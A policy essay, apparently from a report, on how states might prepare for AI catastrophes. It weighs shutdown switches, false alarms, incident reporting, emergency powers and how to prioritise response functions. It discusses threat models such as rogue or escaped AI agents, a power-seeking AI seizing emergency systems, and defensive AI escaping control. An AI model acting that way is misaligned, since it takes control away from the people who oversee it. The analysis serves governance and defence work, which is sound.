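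Fear of coercion can also weaken the defence against a takeover. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, suggests that Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible, since they are cheap to run and perform about as well as American ones. A country that runs such a model on its own computers need not worry that Washington will order its access cut off, but the developer also cannot shut the model down if it goes wrong.

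Reiners thinks the European fears are overblown. He describes the June order as a hasty reaction with the only tool the administration had, and points out that it could coerce allies in less self-destructive ways than closing the services of the country's most profitable companies. That is a fair reading of one episode, but allies also have to plan for future US governments. The EU's most senior digital official asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models, but did not get a guarantee.

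Giving up the switch would be a mistake because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, authorities may need to close a data centre quickly if a rogue AI is running there or somebody is using it for a large cyberattack. A better design would leave each switch with the country where the computers are. Other governments could ask that country to use the switch but could not operate it. The switch would cut the power or the network at the building, so the chips would not need a remote control. A safety order should also stop the system for everyone, including citizens of the country that issues the order, because a government that would lose the system too has less reason to invent an emergency. The June order named only foreigners, which made it look like a trade weapon.

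### Ten false alarms a year

An automatic cut-off can act without waiting for a minister, but it also acts on mistakes that a person might have noticed. Suppose a country's monitoring raises 10,000 alerts a year and the cut-off wrongly treats 0.1% of them as a takeover, causing ten needless shutdowns a year. If a real takeover attempt occurs once in five years and the cut-off always catches it, only one of the 51 shutdowns in that period will be justified.

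Suppose also that the country spends three weeks of each year in a tense dispute with a rival. If the needless shutdowns come at random times, there is a 44% chance at least one will fall within those weeks. The government might then blame the rival for the outage, and the rival might think the government was closing its networks to prepare for an attack.

The table compares this cut-off with two alternatives. In one, a person spends ten minutes on each alarm and rejects 90% of the false ones. In the other, a second detector has to confirm each alarm before anything happens, and it wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. All the numbers are invented, and every design is assumed to catch the real attempts.

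| Design | Needless shutdowns a year | Chance that a given shutdown is justified | Chance of a needless shutdown during the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 10 | 2% | 44% |
| A person checks for ten minutes | 1 | 17% | 6% |
| Two independent detectors | 0.1 | 67% | 0.6% |

American missile warning had a similar problem. According to The Harvard Crimson, between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what their displays showed, and another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack. There was no attack, but five cases went as far as a "threat assessment conference". That is about 0.13% of the total, close to the rate in the invented example.

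The most serious of the five came on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a massive Soviet attack entered the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Ten fighters took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. NORAD took three minutes to recognise the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. An automatic system that responded within two minutes would have acted on the false data. The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

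Repairs helped only partly. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents caused another false warning of attack. Technicians added a check to recognise a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the error when it recurred three days later, and bomber crews started their engines. In 1981 GAO, the American government's audit office, expected new procedures to prevent these particular errors, but its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, still reported false events.

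Human safeguards held in all these cases. Supporters of automatic response can reply that missiles take up to half an hour to arrive, whereas an AI might leave no time for anyone to check. The risk of pausing to check depends on how fast the AI spreads. During a ten-minute check, the number of copies would grow by 26% if it doubles every 30 minutes, but would quadruple if it doubles every five minutes.

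Governments could therefore let machines take only small steps that people can easily undo, such as isolating one cluster of computers. These steps should not touch essential services, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the simple case for an off switch holds only if using it creates no greater hazard. Anything larger should require a person's approval, or at least confirmation from a second detector that shares no hardware or software with the first. Rivals could also agree on a signal that a cut-off sends them automatically when it trips, so they do not have to guess why a data centre has gone offline.

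### Finding culprits while asking for confessions

After the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since the false warning came from simulation software rather than from someone choosing the wrong tape. Blaming one person for an accident discourages others from admitting mistakes. Attributing AI incidents discourages reporting in the same way, because a company that reports an escaped agent risks a lawsuit, and a government that passes the report on may invite countermeasures.

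A 1974 air crash showed that people can die when airlines don't share their mistakes. On 1 December a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

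The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the same agency could take away their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA still investigates violations, but it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots and others have since filed more than two million reports.

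Denmark made reporting confidential and free of punishment in 2001. Its air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase shows that people speak up more when they feel safe, but not, by itself, that flying became safer.

An attacker could use the same protection by calling a deliberate intrusion an accident and reporting it on time. The American scheme limits this danger by protecting only the report, so investigators can still use whatever they find elsewhere. For AI, one body could receive reports, and a separate body with no access to its files could investigate responsibility. A company that hid an incident would lose its protection. States could promise not to take countermeasures over an accident that the other side reported promptly and helped to stop, while keeping their claims for compensation.

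States will trust such a promise less than pilots trust NASA's, because a pilot who admits a mistake mainly fears a regulator, whereas a government that does so also has to face its voters and rivals.

### What a helpful warning gives away

An explanation of how an AI agent escaped also shows how to escape, and sharing details of software flaws carries a similar risk. Since 2008 Microsoft has told trusted security companies about flaws in its software early, so that they can protect their customers before attackers learn of them. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member for leaking. In 2025, after hackers linked to China attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped them. It also stopped sending some Chinese members sample attack code, which it replaced with a written description.

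Transcripts from a laboratory's best model show what the model can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that states currently cannot check each other's AI development without a degree of openness that could harm their security and speed up the transfer of technology between them. Sharing such information to prevent a takeover could then make the race between rivals worse. *International AI Institutions* mentions a similar problem with joint research, citing concerns that international projects with access to advanced models might leak them.

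The conflict is mild in the first hours, when states mostly need server addresses and file fingerprints. It becomes serious once investigators want to know why an agent acted as it did, because they can learn that only from the transcripts and perhaps the model itself.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on a comparable problem with nuclear weapons. Inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but the exact measurements were secret. Engineers built instruments that took the measurements inside a closed system and showed the inspectors only a green or a red light. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but the project ended in 2002 and the governments never used them for inspections.

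*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a similar device, built into AI chips, that would act as a trusted third party and verify compliance without exposing private data. Its enclosure would have to resist tampering by highly motivated states. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats engineering as the main barrier to controls built into hardware. The plutonium project suggests that persuading two governments to rely on the same device may be just as hard. A yes-or-no answer can also confirm only limited facts, such as whether a stolen password appears in a laboratory's logs. It can't show how an agent chose its targets.

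### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest since 1933. Together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which each emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. But presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran every year since he declared it. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, a requirement Congress ignored for decades.

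France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015 and extended it six times. Within weeks, the police used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit. Before the emergency ended in 2017, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers, as France did when it let its special powers against Covid-19 lapse in the summer of 2022. But a threat from AI may have no clear end, particularly if dormant copies of a system could still be hidden. A government that left its containment measures in place because nobody could rule out this danger would keep control over networks and computing for years. That would give it great power over its citizens at the same time as a gradual loss of control was reducing its need for them.

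AI systems that run the response are a second danger. Gruetzemacher places defensive AI among his mildest measures, which suggests that governments would use it first and most often. But a program free enough to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control. After ten years of relying on defensive AI, few people might remember how to run a national network without it. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of gradual loss of control through dependence and fading skills "slow capture". A power-seeking AI would also have a strong interest in taking over the emergency system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the exploitation of emergency mechanisms by increasingly capable AI as a significant challenge.

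Governments need legal powers to close a data centre, and without automated defences they might lose to an attack that moves faster than people do. But they can decide whether these measures lapse or continue by default. South Africa's constitution ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%, so prolonging the emergency gets harder. During the pandemic, however, the government used a disaster law that let a minister extend the special rules one month at a time without a vote, and they lasted just over two years.

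An AI emergency law should therefore cover every way of obtaining the same powers. The permissions of defensive AI systems should expire on the same day as the emergency, and no AI system should be able to renew its own permissions. Staff would also need to run regular drills without AI, or the permissions would not expire in practice.

### The urgent against the slow

Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, in 1958. His measurements later became some of the most important evidence of climate change, but budget cuts interrupted them for about three months in early 1964. Measurements of how much influence humans retain would be similarly vulnerable because they may show nothing remarkable for years, whereas a crisis centre can point to a recent attack when it asks for money.

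Voters encourage this. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Crisis centres are also a form of preparedness, so they could lose funding in quiet years. One visible incident would revive their budget, but a slow decline in human influence might never produce such an incident.

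There is a serious argument for putting crises first, since a takeover next year would make a baseline for 2035 worthless, while a one-year delay in measuring a slow trend does limited damage. But this doesn't justify underfunding measurement, because measurement is inexpensive. Sharma and colleagues needed only one week of conversations for their study of chatbot users, and much of the economic data already exists.

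Skilled people are scarcer than money, and *International AI Institutions* reports a concern that an international safety project might draw researchers away from the companies building the most advanced AI. A new crisis body could do the same. The review also suggests combining functions, for example in a forum that builds scientific and political consensus and possibly handles emergencies. One institution would cost less than two, but staff who share a manager with the emergency team will probably spend their time on emergencies. It would be better for separate teams to share data. Crisis teams could record each incident in the categories that statisticians use, while the statisticians had their own staff and a budget fixed for ten years.

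### Which conflicts can design remove?

| Conflict | Kind | What remains after good design |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution against no-blame reporting | Design removes most of it | States that lie about an attack |
| Crisis bodies against measurement | Design removes most of it | Ministers' limited attention |
| Automatic response against false alarms | Trade-off | Every check takes time or may miss a real attack |
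| Detailed sharing against secrecy | Trade-off | The facts that explain an incident best are often the most sensitive |
| Shutdown against coercion | Depends on whether takeover or conflict is likelier | A switch that an enemy can still attack |
| Emergency powers and defensive AI against human control | Depends on whether takeover or gradual loss is likelier | Dependence on systems that people keep for their protection |

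Better detectors would ease the trade-off over false alarms, and instruments like the plutonium detector would ease the trade-off over secrecy, but neither trade-off would disappear.

For the last two conflicts between preparations, governments need only a rough estimate of how likely one catastrophe is relative to the other, not the probability of each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown switch would prevent 100 units of harm in a takeover but add 20 in a conflict among rival AI systems. The switch is worth building if a takeover is more than a fifth as likely as such a conflict. If host-country control reduced the added harm to 5 units, the threshold would fall to a twentieth, and governments that disagreed widely about the relative likelihoods could still agree to build the switch.

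## Which functions should be built first?

States have to choose which functions to build before they know which catastrophe they will face, if any. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on a similar problem. About 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, considered five scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

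Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, sort possible policies into "no regrets" actions, which would probably help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Incident monitoring and protocols for coordinated emergency response are no-regrets actions. The necessary bets include the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating superintelligence, and joint limits on how far societies automate their decisions.

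But the no-regrets list also includes encouraging people to adopt reliable AI tools widely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn elsewhere that adopting AI too extensively could hasten gradual disempowerment, so a government might well regret this policy. It is safer to check each function against each scenario separately.

### Ten functions and three scenarios

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence on each function, and several are open to dispute. "Essential" means states would probably fail without the function, and "harmful" means it could make the catastrophe worse or more likely.

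| Function | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact points | Essential: a shutdown request must reach someone within minutes | Irrelevant: no event calls for a phone call at night | Essential: a state can explain an accident before its rival retaliates |
| Shared definitions | Useful: officers know which events justify a request | Essential: without them, countries cannot compare their figures | Useful: both sides know which events to report |
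| Evidence preservation | Useful: logs help to trace copies | Useful: old data provide a baseline | Essential: an accused state needs records to clear itself |
| Joint exercises | Essential: they expose orders that nobody can carry out | Useful: a day without AI shows whether people can take work back | Useful: officers on both sides get used to the channel |
| Early notification | Essential: other countries must know what to look for | Irrelevant: there is no single event to report | Useful: an accident looks less like an attack if its owner reports it |
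| Joint diagnosis | Useful: governments need it before asking for shutdowns abroad | Irrelevant: an emergency team has nothing to investigate | Essential: it can separate an accident from an attack |
| Attribution | Useful: mainly afterwards, to prevent a repeat | Irrelevant: there is no culprit | Essential: retaliation against the wrong state could start a war |
| Joint shutdown | Essential: one surviving copy can spread again | Harmful: emergency powers may outlast the emergency | Harmful: a rival could misuse the switch or fake an order |
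| Deconfliction | Useful: a sudden shutdown looks less like preparation for war | Irrelevant: no forces are about to collide | Essential: fast systems leave no time for a call |
| Long-run measurement | Irrelevant: yearly figures come too late | Essential: nobody would notice the decline otherwise | Irrelevant: yearly figures come too late |

No function is essential in all three scenarios, and only shared definitions, evidence preservation and joint exercises help in every one. Joint shutdown is the only function rated harmful in any scenario. Better design would reduce the harm, for example by letting each country control the switch for the computers it hosts.

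### Do the cheap functions help against a slow decline?

Contact points, definitions, evidence preservation, diagnosis and exercises are cheap and suit almost any emergency, so they look like the obvious functions to build first. But a gradual loss of control isn't an emergency. A duty officer available at all hours would have nobody to call about labour's share of GDP, and a joint diagnosis team of security experts would also have nothing to do.

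The other three help, but only if governments adapt them. For example, a shared definition of an "AI incident" does not help governments track a gradual loss of control. Tracking that requires common categories of harm and an agreed way to calculate AI's share of the economy. The same committee could oversee both the definition and these measures, but it would need different experts for each.

In a crisis, preserving evidence means freezing logs within minutes. For gradual loss of control, it means keeping old conversation samples, the models that rated them, and records of how offices worked before they adopted AI. If companies and ministries delete this material, nobody in 2040 will be able to reconstruct how much people still decided for themselves in 2026.

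Exercises are the easiest to adapt. A drill for a joint shutdown usually ends when the data centres shut down. Governments could extend it by a day, have ministries work without the systems that a real shutdown would switch off, and record every task that staff could no longer do. They would learn something about both scenarios from one exercise.

A government that builds these functions only for sudden events should not count them as protection against gradual loss.

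### Three ways to choose

Suppose a group of states can fund only one of four projects. One of them, "the basics", combines contact points, definitions, evidence preservation and exercises. The invented scores below show how many units of harm each project would prevent in each scenario, and a negative score means the project adds harm. The states think that if one of the three catastrophes happens, there is a 20% chance it will be a takeover, a 50% chance of gradual loss of control and a 30% chance of conflict.

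| Project | Takeover (20%) | Gradual loss (50%) | Conflict (30%) | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint shutdown | 10 | −1 | −2 | 0.9 | −2 | 10 |
| Deconfliction | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3.0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-run measurement | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 10 |
| The basics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 |

The states could use any of three rules:

- Highest expected value: multiply each score by the probability of its scenario and add up the results. Deconfliction gets 3 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.0. Measurement gets 3.5, the highest, so the states would choose measurement.
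- Best worst case: compare the lowest score of each project. The basics never score below 1, so the states would choose the basics.
- Least regret: subtract each score from the best score that any project achieves in the same scenario. In a takeover, states that had chosen deconfliction would get 3 when they could have had 10, a regret of 7. No other project has a largest regret as low as 7, so the states would choose deconfliction.

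Each rule leads to a different project, and each has a weakness. Expected value requires probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

Under the best-worst-case rule, states would choose the basics over deconfliction, giving up 6 units of prevented harm in a conflict and 1 in a takeover to gain just 1 in a gradual loss. The result also changes if they count the harm that remains instead of the harm they prevent. If a takeover did 100 units of harm and the other catastrophes 50 each, a takeover would always be the worst outcome. Joint shutdown would leave the least harm in a takeover, 90 units, so states following the same rule would choose it instead.

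How two projects rank by least regret can depend on which other projects are on the list. Suppose the list gains a treaty to halt AI development, which would score 16 in a takeover and no better than the existing projects in the other catastrophes. The largest regret for deconfliction rises from 7 to 13, while that for joint shutdown stays at 10, so shutdown now ranks above deconfliction although neither project has changed.

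The rules can't settle the choice, but they show what someone has to believe in order to prefer one project to another.

### When a takeover becomes likelier

In the next table, the chance of a takeover rises, while the chances of gradual loss of control and of conflict stay in a ratio of five to three. The figures are expected values.

| Project | 20% chance of takeover | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
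| Joint shutdown | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Deconfliction | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Long-run measurement | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| The basics | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Measurement is the best project if the chance of a takeover is below about 31%, deconfliction if it is between about 31% and 38%, and joint shutdown if it is higher. Well-informed people's estimates of that chance differ by far more than the gap between these thresholds, so they would also disagree about which project is best.

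The basics are not the best choice under any scenario, but their value hardly changes from one scenario to another. They are therefore a robust investment, one that is worthwhile in every case.

Cost and time matter too. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years, and that a project helps only once it is finished. One that takes four years to build then loses 40% of its value. With the chance of a takeover back at 20%, and with costs and building times that are also invented, the order changes:

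| Project | Cost | Years to build | Expected value after the delay | Value per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basics | $5 million | 1 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| Long-run measurement | $20 million | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Deconfliction | $30 million | 4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Joint shutdown | $60 million | 6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The basics now come first because they are cheap and quick, and they would still do so if the chance of a takeover were 50%. The table probably undervalues them because it treats the projects as independent. A joint shutdown, for example, would fail without contact points to receive the request and exercises to find out what goes wrong.

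The last column shows what to pay for first if money is short, but not what to start first. Joint shutdown takes longest to build, so states that want it within six years have to start now. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach a similar conclusion. They note that governments would normally put no-regrets policies first and only prepare the bets. But they think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, because AI may advance suddenly and acting now costs little compared with the harm at stake. In the example, all four projects cost $115 million, which a group of rich countries could easily afford. They would find it harder to spare enough skilled negotiators and ministers' time.

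The most defensible plan is therefore to set up the basics within a year, while also starting to measure, to capture a baseline, and beginning the slower negotiations over deconfliction and shutdown.

### Does one scenario deserve all the money?

Supporters of a halt would reject this way of spreading the effort. Scher and colleagues accept that advanced AI could also destabilise economies or trigger wars, but they think humanity could probably survive those disasters, while a takeover by a superintelligence would be permanent. They consider a halt the only acceptable answer to that danger and expect it to ease the others too. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

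The stakes are high enough that expected value supports building the functions needed for a halt. A halt that would prevent 1,000 units of harm in a takeover would be worth 10 units even if the chance of a takeover were only 1%. That is more than any project in the example is worth.

However, states can only make a halt more likely, not guarantee one. Efforts that raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point would be worth 0.1 units, less than the basics, while efforts that raised it by 30 points would be worth 3. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether Washington and Beijing can be persuaded. One country stopping alone would not remove the need to persuade both. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

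In the first year or two, the two sides would want many of the same things. The gradual route to a halt starts with measures to build confidence and transparency, which would need reliable contacts and agreed definitions. But supporters of a halt would object to delaying the larger negotiation until the basics were working. They would object because nobody can predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and because Scher and colleagues expect hardware to keep spreading in the meantime, which would make a later halt harder to verify.

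### Are the basics too thin?

The basics help everywhere, but they can prevent little. They would not stop a company from training a dangerous system, a navy from giving its boats reckless instructions, or a ministry from automating its last human decision. They mostly limit the damage afterwards, and sometimes they fail even at that. In 1995 Norway warned Russia about its research rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews.

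Contact points and standard messages are more valuable as parts of a larger system. In the earlier time budget, letting duty officers decide made a joint shutdown much faster, but only because every government already had these basics in place. Governments may build only the basics, hold an exercise every year and announce that they are prepared. To guard against this, they could end each exercise by publishing a list of the legal powers that officers lacked and a date by which ministers must respond.

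### Should states prepare for the aftermath of a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that states will build much before something goes badly wrong. Writing for Chatham House, they argue that rapid progress "may only" become possible when a crisis has made inaction too costly. The United States has little reason to bind its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. They recommend that states prepare now for the short period after a crisis in which governments might agree to much more. States should have ready

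- draft treaties with a fixed core and optional parts to suit the crisis,
- agreed "red lines" that would set emergency protocols in motion,
- national AI safety institutes with a formal role in crises,
- cross-border teams of technical experts, at first among allies, and
- diplomatic back-channels, tested in exercises.

Drafts written in advance have helped before. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before they were ready to adopt it.

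Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced lasting international rules for banks, with Covid-19, which produced much less. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people already trust the experts in the field, and institutions exist that can coordinate. With Covid-19, governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other.

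The three AI catastrophes do badly by these standards. A conflict among rival AI systems would probably resemble Covid-19, with each side blaming the other. A gradual loss of control might never produce a crisis. A takeover would threaten every major power, but if it succeeded, states would be unable to sign an agreement afterwards. The approach therefore suits a near miss or a serious accident better than any of the three catastrophes. States adopted the convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl accident, for example. The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. That timing is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

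States also sometimes act without a crisis if they have to give up little. In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons without an AI disaster to prompt them. Contact points and definitions also require little of states, so there is less reason to wait for a disaster before agreeing on them than before agreeing on limits to training.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best, but keeping drafts takes almost no resources, so they belong with the basic functions. A draft for gradual loss of control would need a different trigger, such as a breach of an agreed tolerance threshold, because that scenario might never produce a crisis.

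### How far have states got?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work. They graded each country on 22 indicators, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. They say a country in the top two of the five grades has "relatively stable arrangements".

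| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and shared standards | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, sharing of cases and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling how AI is deployed | 5 |

Countries are much more willing to join international bodies than to warn each other or practise together. About 40% have relatively stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery. The World Internet Conference recommends closing the gaps with common fields for incident reports, specialist contact points across borders, agreed response deadlines and joint exercises. These are close to the basics in the example.

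The figures are rough because the researchers could count only what they found in public, and they caution that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it. The notification indicator also combines several things, including membership of emergency networks such as FIRST, so it does not show how many countries have rehearsed an AI emergency together. Thirteen of the 24 countries are rich, so the average country worldwide has probably done less.

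The World Internet Conference reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair AI development. In a statement, the chair of a conference held at the same time called for international mechanisms to manage AI crises. Wilkinson and colleagues see the existing network of national AI safety institutes as the best place for rapid-response teams. The network has tested models jointly, but it would need a wider mandate to respond to emergencies.

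The assessment leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover deconfliction, and it ended before Washington and Beijing announced their channel. None of its 22 indicators covers how much influence people keep over the economy, the state or culture, so a country could get the top grade on all of them without having begun to measure a gradual loss of control.
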